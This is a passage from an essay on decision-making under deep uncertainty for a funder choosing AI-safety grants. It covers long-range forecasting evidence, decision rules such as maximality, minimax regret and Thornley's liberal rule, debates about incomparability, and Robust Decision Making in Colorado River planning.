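He answers first that if AI speeds up technology so much that a century of change happens in a decade, predicting the next decade is like predicting the twentieth century from 1900. The difficulty depends more on how many unfamiliar things happen than on how many years pass. Nobody has experience shaping the values of a system more intelligent than people, and an attempt to prevent one lock-in could bring about a worse one. He gives a similar answer to people who would rather build up money and knowledge to use later.

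The reply still partly succeeds. A near event makes it easier to estimate how the grant changes the probabilities of the attractor states, especially through familiar steps such as whether a company's safety team can block a release. But it barely helps with estimating the values of those states, which the formula also requires. Aiming at a near event therefore helps a funder a lot if they are confident that one state is better than another, but very little otherwise.

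### Cases that seem obvious

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell starts from the claim that some actions are obviously better than others for the world as a whole. If three plausible premises imply that none are, he argues, we should conclude that one of the premises is false.

A reader asked DiGiovanni about a choice between torturing one's family and friends and giving $100 to a charity that reduces the suffering of farmed shrimp. DiGiovanni accepted that impartial consequences don't settle even this choice, but said that other moral reasons clearly do. He thinks we can judge which action has better total consequences only by working through those consequences, not by perceiving it directly, so our confidence in the judgment can't exceed our understanding of them. This explains quite well why torture seems so obviously wrong even if nobody can add up its effects. It is less convincing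 to anyone who finds it just as obvious that torture has worse total consequences, and neither side has an independent way to check.

Easier cases show that the conclusion can't hold for every imaginable choice. An essay in the 2026 competition runs through a series of them, and assumes that human extinction would be bad:

- leaving alone a button that is certain to wipe out humanity
- stopping a superintelligent AI that is trying to do so
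- stopping a group of expert bioengineers with the same aim
- persuading the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously
- recruiting people to work on AI safety.

The first choice has no side effects worth considering. The second has a small one, since people who survived a failed attack might prepare better for the next. The side effects become more important with each further choice. DiGiovanni is in effect claiming that we lose the ability to rank the options before we reach any choice that people actually face. The three premises don't establish where that happens. The funder can place her own grant in a series like this, find the last choice she would make with confidence, and identify what changes at the next one. If she can't, she has less reason to suspend judgement about her grant.

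Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that nobody can model every consequence of an ordinary decision either, yet people don't suspend judgement about what to eat for lunch. DiGiovanni agrees that the two cases differ in degree. We know how sandwiches affect the body, and people have long eaten them without surprises, so the chance that we have missed something deadly is tiny. For the long-run effects of AI policy, we understand the mechanisms poorly and have no comparable record of success.

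In the competition's discussion, Ngo's objection led to the question of whether we would still be clueless if we had a theory of politics as good as twentieth-century economics. If we only lack the theory, the funder could pay people to develop it. But her money would not help much if nobody could ever test such a theory against the far future, or if some possibilities lie beyond any theory. DiGiovanni doubts that a theory that good would be enough, because improving the far future by starting an AI safety movement is so unlike anything the theory would be based on.

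### How well people forecast over long periods

Intuition might help where explicit models can't. Gregory Lewis, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that good forecasters beat chance on complicated political questions, often with very little thought, and suggests that similar guesses about which actions are better should be worth something. If the funder's intuition picks the right sign with probability a, and the possible gain and loss are both of size s, the expected value of following it is (2a − 1) × s, which is positive even at 51% accuracy. But she has never seen her intuition scored on such questions. If its accuracy could be anything from 45% to 60%, the expected value could be anything from −0.1s to +0.2s. The reply therefore needs evidence that this kind of intuition beats chance.

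Very few studies have followed forecasts for decades. One is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, participants estimated how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also forecast border changes, including secessions. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only a minority were specialists in either subject. The penalties below are Brier scores, on which someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 and a perfect forecaster gets 0.

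| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which a change happened within 25 years | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
| Average penalty for specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average penalty for everyone else | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in the penalty for each extra year ahead | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons clearly outperformed non-specialists. They also beat a formula that was given the overall rate of change in advance, but not which countries would change. Specialists in borders did no better than non-specialists, though both groups beat the formula. So people can forecast with some skill over 25 years, which is more than many sceptics expected. Part of the rise in penalties is automatic, because more things change in 25 years than in five.

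Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small, their forecasters were hurried, and their scale moved in steps of a tenth, so 65% of all the answers were zero. They also chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. When they rescored the answers as if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, the nuclear specialists' advantage grew. When they supposed instead that a nuclear war had happened, the advantage disappeared, so a single large surprise was enough to remove the skill they had measured.

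The record for AI is shorter but more recent. In a 2022 tournament, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) estimated risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

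These errors fit the worry about biased sampling. If a forecaster had concluded from the climate questions that people expect too much of new technology, and had lowered her AI forecasts to compensate, those forecasts would have become less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the tournament's early questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the funder can't settle a dispute about lock-in by asking whoever scored best.

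In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for lessons in past forecasts of ten years or more and found that most were hard to learn from. Many were too vague to score, and few gave probabilities. Even when a forecast was precise, the information needed to check it was often secret, unreliable or no longer collected.

A question about the value of a lock-in is harder than any of these. Nobody has been able to check an answer, and the funder is also asking about the difference between a future in which she makes her grant and one in which she doesn't, only one of which will happen. Good scores on elections or borders are therefore very weak evidence that anyone can judge that difference. They do give her reason to use forecasters for the early links on her map, such as whether a legislature will pass a bill. She should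 ask several and take the median, which in the tournament was much more accurate than the typical individual. She should also compare the median with a simple continuation of the trend, which even the median failed to beat.

### Counting the reversals

The funder can get some idea of how much she is missing by keeping a log of considerations that have reversed a judgement in her field. For each, she should record the intervention, the old judgement, the new consideration, the date and the direction of the change. DiGiovanni suggests several possible entries.

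| Intervention | Why it looked good | What might reverse the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Warning people about the dangers of AGI | More people would work on safety | The warnings may have encouraged people to found AGI companies |
| Telling people that farm animals are intelligent | People would eat fewer of them | They may switch to smaller animals, so that more animals suffer |
| Putting US AGI development under government control | The US would stay ahead of China | If China is far behind, the main effect may be to make a coup easier |

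She should be strict about what goes in the log. A participant in the competition's discussion objected that people had known about some of these dangers for years. Nick Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011, and Tomasik wrote about the switch to smaller animals in 2007. On this view, people misjudged risks they knew about and have found few really new considerations since 2016. DiGiovanni replies that they knew of the risks only in outline, which is itself a form of unawareness. The log should therefore separate new ideas from old ideas that turned out to matter more than people thought. New ideas are evidence about the catch-all, while the old ones call for wider ranges on the existing map. Some discoveries will leave a judgement unclear instead of reversing it, and DiGiovanni's argument would belong in the log as one of these. In Aldred and Tremlett's account of the competition,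 Aldred describes it as the most crucial consideration since longtermism.

To estimate how many considerations are still missing, she can use ecologists' method for counting fish in a lake. She asks two people to list every important consideration about her grant without consulting each other. Suppose the first lists 12, the second lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's items, so the second person's 10 are probably about half of all the considerations, and the total is about 20. Together the two people found 16, so about 4 are missing. If 2 of the 16 were strong enough to reverse the judgement, she can expect roughly 4 × 2/16 = 0.5 further reversals.

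Her present judgement is right if the number of further reversals is even, because each pair cancels. If reversals occur independently and she expects m of them, the probability of an even number is (1 + e^(−2m))/2.

| Further reversals she expects | Chance that the present sign is right |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 68% |
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 51% |

If she expects 0.5 reversals, and each reversal changes the sign of the effect but not its size, the +0.0058 of estimate 1a shrinks to about +0.0021. The estimate stays positive however many reversals she expects, but only because the formula gives favourable and unfavourable judgements the same chance of being overturned. If her log shows that favourable judgements are overturned three times as often as unfavourable ones, the chance that a favourable one is right falls towards one in four as discoveries accumulate. A new consideration may also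 involve much larger stakes than the old ones, in which case it is a mistake to keep the size fixed.

The estimate of how many considerations are missing is probably also too low. Two people who have read the same books will list many of the same considerations, and the method will then give a low estimate even if many are missing. At least one of the two should therefore come from outside her own circle.

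## Decision rules for when the estimates disagree

The funder may run every test, allow for what she has missed, and still find that the probability distributions in her representor favor different options. If she had a single distribution, she would choose the option with the highest expected value. But she has several expected values for each option, so she needs a rule for choosing between the options. Philosophers and economists have proposed many such rules, and they can lead to different choices from the same numbers.

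### Four options and six rules

Suppose she is comparing a large research grant (A), a campaign for stricter laws (B), a small training course for researchers (C) and making no grant (D). People who keep control of AI usually lock in something good under the first distribution and something bad under the third, with the second in between. The numbers are illustrative.

| Option | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 |
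|---|---|---|---|
| A: research grant | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| B: campaign | 9 | −2 | −8 |
| C: training course | 2 | 0.5 | −2.2 |
| D: no grant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D is zero throughout because the other values measure the difference from making no grant. Six rules give these verdicts:

| Rule | What it permits or selects | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Any option, unless another has a higher expected value on every distribution | A, B, C and D |
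| Liberal rule | Any option that is best on at least one distribution | A, B and D |
| Maximin | The option whose lowest expected value is highest | D |
| Minimax regret | The option whose largest regret is smallest | A |
| Midpoint rule | The option with the highest midpoint between its lowest and highest expected values | A |
| Hurwicz rule | The option with the highest weighted average of its lowest and highest expected values | D, A or B, depending on the weight |

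An option's regret on a distribution is how far it falls short of the best option on that distribution. If the funder makes no grant, for example, her regret on the first distribution is 9, because the campaign would have been worth 9.

| Option | Regret on 1 | Regret on 2 | Regret on 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 7 |
| D | 9 | 2 | 0 | 9 |

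The midpoints are 1 for the research grant (A), 0.5 for the campaign (B), −0.1 for the course (C) and 0 for making no grant (D). Under the Hurwicz rule, the funder gives a weight w between 0 and 1 to each option's highest value and 1 − w to its lowest. The research grant then scores 6w − 4(1 − w) = 10w − 4, the campaign 17w − 8, the course 4.2w − 2.2, and making no grant 0. Making no grant scores highest when w is below 0.4, the research grant when w is between 0.4 and 4/7 (about 0.57), and the campaign when w is above 4/7, so the course never scores highest.

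### What maximality leaves open

Maximality permits all four options because, in any pair, each option does better than the other on at least one distribution. For example, the research grant does better than no grant on the first two distributions but worse on the third. The course is worse than the research grant on the first two but does less damage on the third.

The rule's main attraction is that the funder never has to claim an advantage that doesn't hold on all her distributions. If two options rank the same way on all of them, she adopts that ranking, and otherwise she treats the options as incomparable. Any other rule that ranks options in pairs by their expected values will sometimes make her prefer an option that is no better on one of her distributions.

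Mogensen uses maximality to argue that common rankings of charities lack support, such as ranking the Against Malaria Foundation above the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Long-run effects dominate this comparison, but it is very hard to assign them even roughly precise probabilities, and tiny changes in those probabilities can reverse the ranking. He concludes that a representor that fits the evidence will contain at least one distribution on which Make-A-Wish comes out ahead. Under maximality, an impartial donor therefore has no preference for the malaria charity, however many children's lives its nets save in the near term.

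Mogensen thinks the rule is plausible enough that nobody should draw conclusions that conflict with it, though he doesn't insist that it is correct. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings anyway, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them, gives due weight to long-run effects and doesn't understate our ignorance.

Under maximality, a small improvement to the research grant doesn't settle whether to make it. If the funder adds 0.5 to the grant's value on every distribution, its values become 6.5, 2.5 and −3.5. It is now better than the old research grant, but still incomparable with making no grant, because it does good on the first two distributions and harm on the third. Hare's *Take the sugar* calls this pattern insensitivity to mild sweetening, where someone has no preference between two things and still has none after one of them gets slightly better. Jane's job offer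 showed why this can be reasonable, since few people would let the training of one junior researcher decide their choice of career.

The pattern is harder to defend when the improvement is large, because a large improvement can leave the funder's options unchanged when a slightly larger one would settle the choice. Adding 3.9 to each estimate for the research grant gives 9.9, 5.9 and −0.1, and maximality still permits her to make no grant. Adding 4.1 gives 10.1, 6.1 and 0.1, and she must prefer the research grant.

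Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize in the 2026 competition, makes this complaint with a more disturbing case. A group of beings will be tortured for life unless somebody intervenes. Across the distributions in the representor, the expected effect of intervening ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality therefore permits doing nothing. Vinding finds it implausible that one slightly negative distribution is enough to make inaction permissible when all the others strongly favour intervening.

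One participant in the competition's discussion defended the veto. He argued that each distribution is in the representor only because the evidence doesn't rule it out, and that the evidence gives no reason to treat any of them as an outlier or to defer to the majority. Counting distributions would also be arbitrary, since the funder could split one into ten nearly identical ones and change the count without learning anything. This is a good argument against taking a vote, but it doesn't explain why the size of the possible gains and losses should be irrelevant too.

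Vinding also distinguishes maximality, a rule about which options are permissible, from a stronger claim that often accompanies it. The stronger claim is that there is no impartial reason at all to favour an option unless it does better on every distribution. DiGiovanni's conclusion needs something like this claim, but a funder could accept maximality and reject the claim. She would then have some reason to prefer the research grant but no obligation to choose it.

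### Rules that always give an answer

Maximin suits a funder who is more worried about doing harm than about missing a chance to do good. It also solves Elga's problem of the two bets. Mogensen notes that a bettor who follows maximin and thinks ahead will accept the first bet, because she knows she will then accept the second and be sure to gain $5. If she refused the first, she would refuse the second too and gain nothing.

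But under maximin she must judge each option by its worst estimate, so she would do nothing even in Vinding's torture case. If she measures every option against inaction, inaction always scores zero, and any option with a negative expected value on even one distribution ranks below it. She should therefore act only if some option has a positive expected value on every distribution, and she could already tell whether one does from her sign tests.

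This bias towards inaction depends on what she measures. Suppose the world without any grant would be worth −20 on the first distribution, 0 on the second and 10 on the third. If she adds these figures to each option's effects, she gets the total value of the future under that option.

| Option | Total on 1 | Total on 2 | Total on 3 | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −14 | 2 | 6 | −14 |
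| B | −11 | −2 | 2 | −11 |
| C | −18 | 0.5 | 7.8 | −18 |
| D | −20 | 0 | 10 | −20 |

Maximin now selects the campaign and ranks making no grant last. The grants have the same effects as before, but the worst future is now one where AI would go badly without a grant, and the campaign improves that future most. Someone who defends inaction by appealing to the worst case should therefore say whether she means the worst effect of a grant or the worst future. If she cares about how the future goes, the worst future seems more relevant.

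Minimax regret gives a missed benefit the same weight as a harm of the same size. Making no grant has the largest regret in the table, because it gives up 9 units on the first distribution. The research grant does best under this rule because it is never more than 4 units behind the best option. Adding the same background value to every option doesn't change the regrets, since they depend only on the differences between options on the same distribution.

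However, the rule's choice can depend on options the funder would never choose, so an adviser could change her decision by adding a terrible proposal to her list. Suppose someone adds a reckless campaign, E, worth 15 on the first distribution and −20 on the other two. The rule rejects E because its largest regret is 22. But E raises the best available value on the first distribution from 9 to 15. This increases the research grant's largest regret from 4 to 9, while the original campaign's stays at 8, so the rule now selects the original campaign.

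With the Hurwicz rule, the funder at least has to state how much weight she gives to the best outcome relative to the worst. Before choosing a weight, she can also check the thresholds at which the preferred option changes. If she thinks the weight should be between 0.45 and 0.55, she will choose the research grant whatever the exact number. But evidence about AI can't determine what the weight should be, and a person who couldn't defend a credence of 0.5 may find a weight of 0.5 no easier to defend.

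The midpoint rule is the Hurwicz rule with a weight of one half. Vinding argues for the midpoint because it favours neither end of the range and has the smallest possible error if the true answer could lie anywhere in the range. Both rules use only the two ends of the range, so if the research grant were worth −3.9 on the second distribution instead of 2, its midpoint would still be 1 and its score under the Hurwicz rule would not change.

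### Preferences that come in degrees

Vinding's own proposal keeps the ends of the range but replaces a yes-or-no verdict with a degree. When an option's effect could be positive or negative, the degree to which it is better than doing nothing is

(lowest + highest) / (highest − lowest).

For the research grant, this is (−4 + 6)/(6 + 4) = 0.2, compared with about 0.06 for the campaign and about −0.05 for the course. An option that is good on every distribution gets 1, and one that is bad on every distribution gets −1. To compare two options, Vinding divides the difference between their midpoints by half the sum of the widths of their ranges, unless one option is better on every distribution. By that formula, the research grant is better than the campaign to a degree of only 0.04.

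Small improvements and near-term benefits now affect the degree. Adding 0.5 to the research grant raises its degree from 0.2 to 0.3, and the degree rises steadily to 1 as the addition approaches 4. The funder's earlier grant with a total of either −90 or +110 gets a degree of 0.1 because of its certain near-term benefit of 10. Under maximality, that benefit would give her no reason to prefer the grant.

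Vinding presents the formula as a simple example and doesn't claim it is the best. Clifton found the idea of graded preferences new and interesting, but he thinks the boundaries of our representors are hopelessly fuzzy, so we may be unable to say that one option is better than another even to some degree. The table's exact numbers hide this problem. If the research grant's lowest value could reasonably be anywhere from −8 to −3, and its highest anywhere from 4 to 7, its degree could be anything from −0.33 to +0.4. DiGiovanni raised a similar worry. When he tries to weigh all the consequences of two options, he sees no reason to think the good end of the range is further from zero than the bad end, or the reverse.

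Vinding accepts that some comparisons will remain unclear, but argues that a graded approach leaves far fewer of them unclear than maximality does. He adds that the funder could compare the best-supported strategy with the worst-supported one, where the difference should be easier to see. That may work for strategies that are far apart, but it helps less with the choice between a research grant and no grant, where the disagreement is about whether the two ends of the range are balanced.

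Clifton also objects that adding the same background value to both options can reverse their ranking. Suppose the world without any grant is worth 10 on the second distribution and 0 on the other two. The totals for the research grant are 6, 12 and −4, with a midpoint of 4. The totals for making no grant are 0, 10 and 0, with a midpoint of 5. Making no grant is now better to a degree of about 0.08, even though the research grant's effects haven't changed. Vinding answers that the background may legitimately affect a comparison of total prospects. But the funder would then have to estimate the value of everything she can't influence before comparing two grants, which is a serious drawback.

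Clifton would instead take the difference between the two options on each distribution and use the midpoint between the largest and smallest differences, so that the background cancels out. This can produce cycles. For example, if three options are worth (1, 1, −2), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, 0, 0) on three distributions, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Clifton isn't sure that this rules the method out, but a funder facing such a cycle would have no best option.

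### Ruling out an option with a coin

Thornley's winning essay tries to get more out of the distributions without ranking everything. He imagines a claim about which we are so ignorant that its probability could be below 1% or above 99%. We can save 100 lives if it is true, save 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. Neither of the two bets beats the certain life on every distribution. But suppose we toss a fair coin to decide which bet to take. If the claim has probability p, the expected number of lives saved is

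0.5 × 100p + 0.5 × 100(1 − p) = 50.

The coin toss therefore saves 50 lives in expectation on every distribution, and saving one life for certain is clearly worse.

The funder can do the same with her training course. If she tosses a coin to choose between the research grant and no grant, the expected values are 3, 1 and −2. These are higher than the course's values of 2, 0.5 and −2.2 on all three distributions. Maximality permitted the course only because the table left out the coin toss. With that option included, even someone who accepts maximality has a reason to rank one option above another, which contradicts DiGiovanni's claim that we can never compare any two options.

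Thornley relies on a general result in decision theory. If an option is not best on any distribution, some random mixture of the other options beats it on all of them. The result assumes a finite number of options and a representor that includes every blend of the distributions in it. For example, an option worth 3, 1 and −1 on the funder's three distributions would not be best on any of them. But on a blend of 45% of the first and 55% of the third, it would be worth 0.8, ahead of 0.5 for the research grant and 0 for no grant, so she would have no reason to rule it out. The course is not best on any blend, because the coin toss beats it on all three distributions.

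This result supports the liberal rule. Thornley concludes that choosing an option is wrong if it is not best on any distribution, and permissible if it is uniquely best on at least one. In practice, he suggests choosing the option that is best by the probabilities you would give if forced to state exact numbers. Clueless people then act much like people with single credences, although they have no grounds for thinking that the option they choose is better than every other.

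Mogensen pointed out in 2019 that the liberal rule might preserve some charity rankings. On a distribution where bednets do harm because they increase the population, paying for family planning would presumably do more good than granting a sick child's wish through Make-A-Wish. If some such alternative beats Make-A-Wish on each distribution where bednets do not, Make-A-Wish is never best, and the liberal rule forbids it. He wasn't sure that suitable alternatives exist, because many sensible-looking programmes fail or have side effects of their own. If the donor can choose only between bednets and Make-A-Wish, the liberal rule and maximality permit the same choices.

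The liberal rule also has drawbacks. The funder may choose the course when the only alternative is the research grant or when the only alternative is making no grant, but not when she has all three options. No pairwise ranking of the options could produce that pattern. Mogensen also points to people who dislike betting on unknown odds. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Offered a $100 prize, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense if they expect fewer than 30 black balls and the second if they expect more than 30, so no single distribution supports both. Mogensen thinks that if this caution is reasonable, it counts in favour of maximality, which allows it.

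### What the judges doubted

Clifton called Thornley's argument neat, but doubted that being best on one probability distribution is a strong reason to choose an option. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best option on one distribution and terrible on another, where the best option is to leave and campaign for a pause. He would not let such weak support override ordinary moral judgement. Thornley replied that his rule concerns only impartial consequences, so an act it forbids can still be permissible because of other moral considerations.

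Thornley argued that giving exactly $5 to Make-A-Wish is never best, because no amount of reflection on our present evidence could lead us to rank it above both giving $4.99 and giving $5.01. He called these two alternatives flanking variants and suggested using such variants as a practical test to rule out other acts. Critics asked why the same reasoning didn't rule out giving any amount to any charity. He answered that on each distribution something has to be best if the options are finite, and that extreme acts, such as giving away all your money, have no variant on one side. He admitted that even extreme acts might fail the test if we treated giving a millisecond earlier or later as a separate option.

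Another participant pointed out that if a cent makes no difference, giving $5 is neither better nor worse than giving a cent more or less, and an option that ties for best might not lose to any mixture. For example, an option that saves 50 lives for certain ties with both of Thornley's bets when the probability is 50%, and no coin toss between the bets beats it at every probability. Thornley agreed that the flanking-variants test doesn't rule acts out. He replaced it with the question of whether reflection could lead someone to rank the act first, or joint first, among all her options, and conceded that this is much harder to answer.

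So the argument succeeds in theory, and the course in the table is a bad choice. But the funder could show this only because she had four options and exact numbers. A real funder has thousands of possible grants, and for most of them she could not say whether they would ever rank first.

The judges still had a doubt about the coin toss. If the coin lands on the research grant, she no longer has a reason to follow it, because she doesn't prefer that grant to the course. The same is true if it lands on making no grant. Clifton thinks it is odd to require someone to prefer a gamble to an option when she knows she won't prefer either result to that option, but he has no better rule to offer.

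Thornley pointed out a stranger implication. A lottery could offer a 97% chance of saving nobody and a 1.5% chance of each of his two bets. It would save 1.5 lives in expectation on every distribution, so it would beat saving one life for certain, even though it would almost certainly save nobody. This is less strange than it looks, because anyone who maximises expected value already accepts gambles that will probably fail.

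The funder may also be able to avoid tossing a coin. If the effects of the research grant are proportional to its size, half the money would be worth 3, 1 and −2, the same as the coin toss. She could then choose a half-sized grant over the course and would have no coin-toss result to reconsider. This doesn't work if the research needs a minimum amount of money to achieve anything.

### Whether incomparability is irrational

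Some philosophers think the search for a rule starts from a mistake, because a rational person would never find two options incomparable. One argument for this view is the money pump, in which a series of acceptable trades leaves a person worse off than when she started. Johan Gustafsson is a prominent defender of such arguments.

Maximality can permit a series of choices that leaves the funder worse off on every distribution. Suppose she has agreed to make the improved research grant, worth 6.5, 2.5 and −3.5. Maximality permits her to cancel it, since it is incomparable with making no grant. For the same reason, it then permits her to make the original research grant, worth 6, 2 and −4. She ends up with 0.5 less on every distribution than if she had kept the improved grant.

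She can reply that she should apply the rule to whole plans. Cancelling and then making the original grant is worse on every distribution than keeping the improved one, so maximality forbids that plan. If the offers come as a surprise, she can still refuse anything worse than an option she has already turned down. A critic will object, as Elga did about the two bets, that she would then treat the same grant differently because of choices that no longer affect its consequences. The money pump shows only that the rule permits her to make trades that lose value, and a funder who keeps a record of what she has turned down should rarely lose value this way.

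Other arguments concern deference to what we would think if we knew more. In Hare's puzzle, a fair coin decides which of two incomparable prizes goes into the left-hand box, and the other goes into the right-hand box. Somebody then adds a dollar to the left-hand box. It now offers the same chance of each prize as the right-hand box, plus a dollar, so it seems obvious that you should take it. But you know that if you could look inside, you would have no preference, because adding a dollar to one prize doesn't make it better than the other. If you should defer to your better-informed self, you have no reason to prefer the left-hand box now. Hare thinks you should still take the left-hand box.

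In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use a similar conflict to argue against incomparability itself. In their example, Patricia could become an artist or a banker. Neither life seems better, and an extra $1,000 in salary wouldn't change that. Now suppose a coin toss decides which of these lives each of two people will lead.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | The first is an artist and the second a banker | The first is a banker and the second an artist |
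| Lottery 2 | Both are artists, with slightly better lives | Both are bankers |

Each person has an equal chance of either life in both lotteries, but the artist's life is slightly better in Lottery 2. Lottery 2 is therefore better for each person, so it seems better overall. Tarsney and his co-authors call the principle behind this inference Personal Good. But if the two lives are incomparable, no outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any outcome of Lottery 1. Under a second principle, Negative Dominance, one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than one of the other's, so Lottery 2 would not be better. Since both principles are plausible, Tarsney and his co-authors conclude that we should give up incomparability.

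Negative Dominance is weaker than the principle of deference in Hare's puzzle, so it is harder to reject. It doesn't forbid taking the dollar, because either prize with a dollar added is better than the same prize alone, and the right-hand box might contain that prize alone. Rejecting deference in Hare's case is therefore not enough to answer the new argument.

Tarsney and colleagues think that both principles are open to dispute and that a defender of incomparability would do best to reject Negative Dominance. Anyone who treats incomparability as disagreement between complete rankings, as the funder does, can easily reject it. Suppose one ranking gives an artist's life 10, the improved version 11 and a banker's life 0, and another gives them 0, 1 and 10. Lottery 1 is worth 10 on both rankings, whichever way the coin lands. Lottery 2 is worth 22 or 0 on the first ranking and 2 or 20 on the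 second, so its expected value is 11 on both. Because Lottery 2 has the higher expected value on every ranking, maximality requires the funder to prefer it.

The funder must then give up the view that she should defer to what she would prefer once she knew the outcome. Clifton's discomfort with Thornley's coin has the same source. Anyone who shares that discomfort has to give up either Thornley's argument against the course or the idea that agreement among all the distributions settles a preference. The funder has more reason to keep the second, because without it she could not even say that the improved research grant is better than the original.

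These arguments, like Elga's argument for exact credences, would not determine which grant she should make, because two rational people could still disagree about whether the research grant is better than no grant.

### Choosing a rule before seeing the answer

With six rules available, a funder can justify the research grant, the campaign or no grant from the same table. She should therefore choose her rule before she works out what each one recommends, just as Jane should fix the ends of her range before she calculates an expected value. Trying each rule on cases where she is sure of the answer can help her choose. If she thinks it would be wrong to do nothing in Vinding's torture case, she can't rely on maximin, or on maximality alone.

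She should start by removing any option that another option or a mixture of options beats on every distribution, since this requires the fewest assumptions. In the table, this removes only the course. Her next step depends on how she interprets the disagreement among her distributions. If she regards possible harm and missed benefit as equally serious, minimax regret and the midpoint rule both favour the research grant, and she can check whether the minimax regret result depends on including a proposal nobody would fund. If she thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, she may prefer to make no grant, but that choice would rest on a moral view about her own responsibility, because the worst case alone would not justify it. If she accepts maximality, she can choose among the research grant, the campaign and no grant for reasons other than their total effects.

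## Comparing options across many scenarios

The rules in the last section took the funder's four options as fixed and chose among them. When public-policy analysts can't agree on probabilities, they often look instead for the conditions under which a plan fails, and then try to improve the plan. They call their problem deep uncertainty, meaning that people can list several plausible futures but can't say which are more likely, or know only that they don't know what could happen. One of their main methods is Robust Decision Making, which researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed around 2000.

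### How Robust Decision Making works

RAND presents the method as a series of steps that analysts and decision-makers repeat together. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) illustrates it with a study from 2000 in which Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should subsidise energy-saving technology as well as taxing carbon.

1. State the options and the goals. Robalino and Lempert compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two. They built a computer model in which many people with different preferences decide how to use energy, and those decisions affect the economy and later choices.
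2. Generate many scenarios. They used data and theory to set a plausible range for each uncertain number in the model. The possible combinations were far too many to run, so they had a search program pick 1,611 to stand in for the rest.
3. Run every option through every scenario. They scored each policy by its regret in each one.
4. Find the conditions under which an option fails. Analysts call this scenario discovery. A program searches the results for a short description of the failures, such as "the tax alone does badly when people learn about a technology by adopting it".
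5. Redesign the option and repeat. Analysts also search the combinations they left out for counterexamples, which may suggest a new policy or a new set of scenarios.

Robalino and Lempert found that the combined policy could beat the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the technology brought increasing returns as its use grew or people learned about it by adopting it. A government could use that result without agreeing on how likely either condition was, because it could look for signs of them in its own economy.

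### Testing plans for the Colorado River

The rules for running Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the main reservoirs on the Colorado River, expired in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency in charge, had to propose new ones without knowing how much drier the river would become. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains that the agency didn't rely on a single probability of failure because that figure depends heavily on assumptions about future flows, and scientists don't agree on those assumptions.

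The agency's analysts combined 400 possible sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs. They ran each of five management plans through the resulting 1,200 futures, which covered 2027 to 2060. They then scored each plan by the percentage of futures in which it met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. The lake's minimum level for generating electricity is 3,490 feet.

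Scenario discovery used a program to find the measure of river flow that best separated success from failure, with each cut-off set so that about 90% of the futures on its safe side met the goal. Under one plan, Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet if the driest ten years averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million, so planners can see that the plan would probably fail if that drought came back, without estimating how likely that is.

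The analysis changed some of the options. The Bureau of Reclamation put a version of its tool online, and by November 2025 people had used it to design 356 strategies. The Bureau says the tool played a major role in shaping the reservoir rules in one of the five plans and helped three agencies set the goals behind another.

Its influence on the final decision is harder to establish. The final plan, set out in the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* (2026), fixes outer limits for ten years and lets officials revise the detailed rules about every two years. The method tends to favour flexible plans like this, but the plan also followed three years of talks and more than 18,000 public comments.

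The method can also show that no available option is good enough. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), even unprecedented cuts in water deliveries may not stabilise the reservoirs if the river becomes critically dry. The method doesn't settle who should bear the losses, either. FOX 13 News' *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired, what happens next?* (2026) reports that the states sharing the river still have no agreement and that Nevada is suing the federal government over its plan.

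### Good enough across the widest range

Once they have their results, many analysts recommend choosing by robust satisficing, which means preferring the option that is good enough across the widest range of scenarios. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) offers it as an alternative to maximising expected value when the probabilities are too uncertain to identify the maximum.

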